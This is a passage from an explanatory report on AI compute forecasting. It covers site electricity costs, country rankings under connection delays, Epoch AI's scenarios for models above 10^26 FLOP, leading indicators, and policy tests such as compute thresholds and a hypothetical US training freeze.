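The electricity result is easy to check. A site drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If electricity is assumed to cost $70 per megawatt-hour, doubling the price adds $61 million a year. The added cost over ten years is about $410 million, with future costs discounted at 8% a year.

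The ranking of countries depends heavily on how quickly each can connect new sites. These positions follow from the results in the paper:

| Change | UAE | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| US sites take a year longer | 1st | 5th | 4th |
| Indian sites start a year sooner | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| War delays UAE sites by 18 months | 4th | 1st | 5th |

A government could reasonably conclude that it should speed up permits and grid connections, but not that its country has a durable advantage, since one year can move the country several places in the ranking.

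The model measures profit for investors rather than national power, but the lead formula gives a rough connection. If a country's compute tripled every year and every new site opened a year late, it would have a third of the compute it would otherwise have. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, the delay would shorten the country's lead by about five months.

### Scenarios, indicators and revisions

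Forecasters use the same models to work out a range of futures and then check which one events are following. For its projection of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI changed three inputs at once to create three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
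| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The researchers also checked whether the scenarios were physically possible. Early versions needed too much electricity, so the researchers cut the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario and from about $300 billion to about $200 billion in the median one. The median scenario would still use about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, around half the power that forecasters expect to be available for all AI.

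Leading indicators can show early which scenario is closest to reality. One is the year the first model trained with more than 10²⁸ FLOP appears, which is 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative.

Spending gives an even earlier signal. On Epoch AI's assumptions about chip prices, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents planned for Colossus 2 in 2026 would cost roughly $12 billion to $24 billion. If the record for computing capacity at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the cost of the largest site will probably pass $30 billion in 2027, three years earlier than in the conservative scenario, which now requires investment to stall soon.

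Forecasters can also use indicators to test assumptions about strategy. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start concentrating its compute in 2026 and put 10% of the world total into one national project. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, one of the larger Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data, had less than 1% of the world total in January. This doesn't rule out a national project spread over many sites, but forecasters should look for signs of one before they keep assuming it.

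The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year and publishes the reasons, which lets readers see whether it keeps erring in the same direction. Frequent revision also risks reacting to noise. METR's correction reduced some time horizons by a fifth, which is equivalent to more than a month of progress if time horizons double every four months. A forecaster who had moved a date earlier because of the original figures would have had to move it back.

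### Testing conclusions against the parameters

Changing the parameters also shows which policy conclusions are safe to act on. One is that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will cover many more models. Spending on the largest training run differs more than 30-fold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, but even the conservative scenario has 61 models above the threshold by 2030, about six times the 2026 figure. The total can't fall, because it includes every model ever released above the threshold, but the method doesn't force it to grow this fast. Lawmakers who use a fixed threshold should therefore plan for more staff or expect to raise it.

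Whether the United States could freeze its training compute for 18 months and stay ahead of China depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Starting seven or nine months behind, China would catch up during the freeze if algorithms improved threefold a year, but not if they improved sixfold. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include both rates. Even at the slower rate, the United States could stay ahead if Chinese progress relies enough on American models. A government considering such a freeze would need to monitor the gap and be ready to change course.
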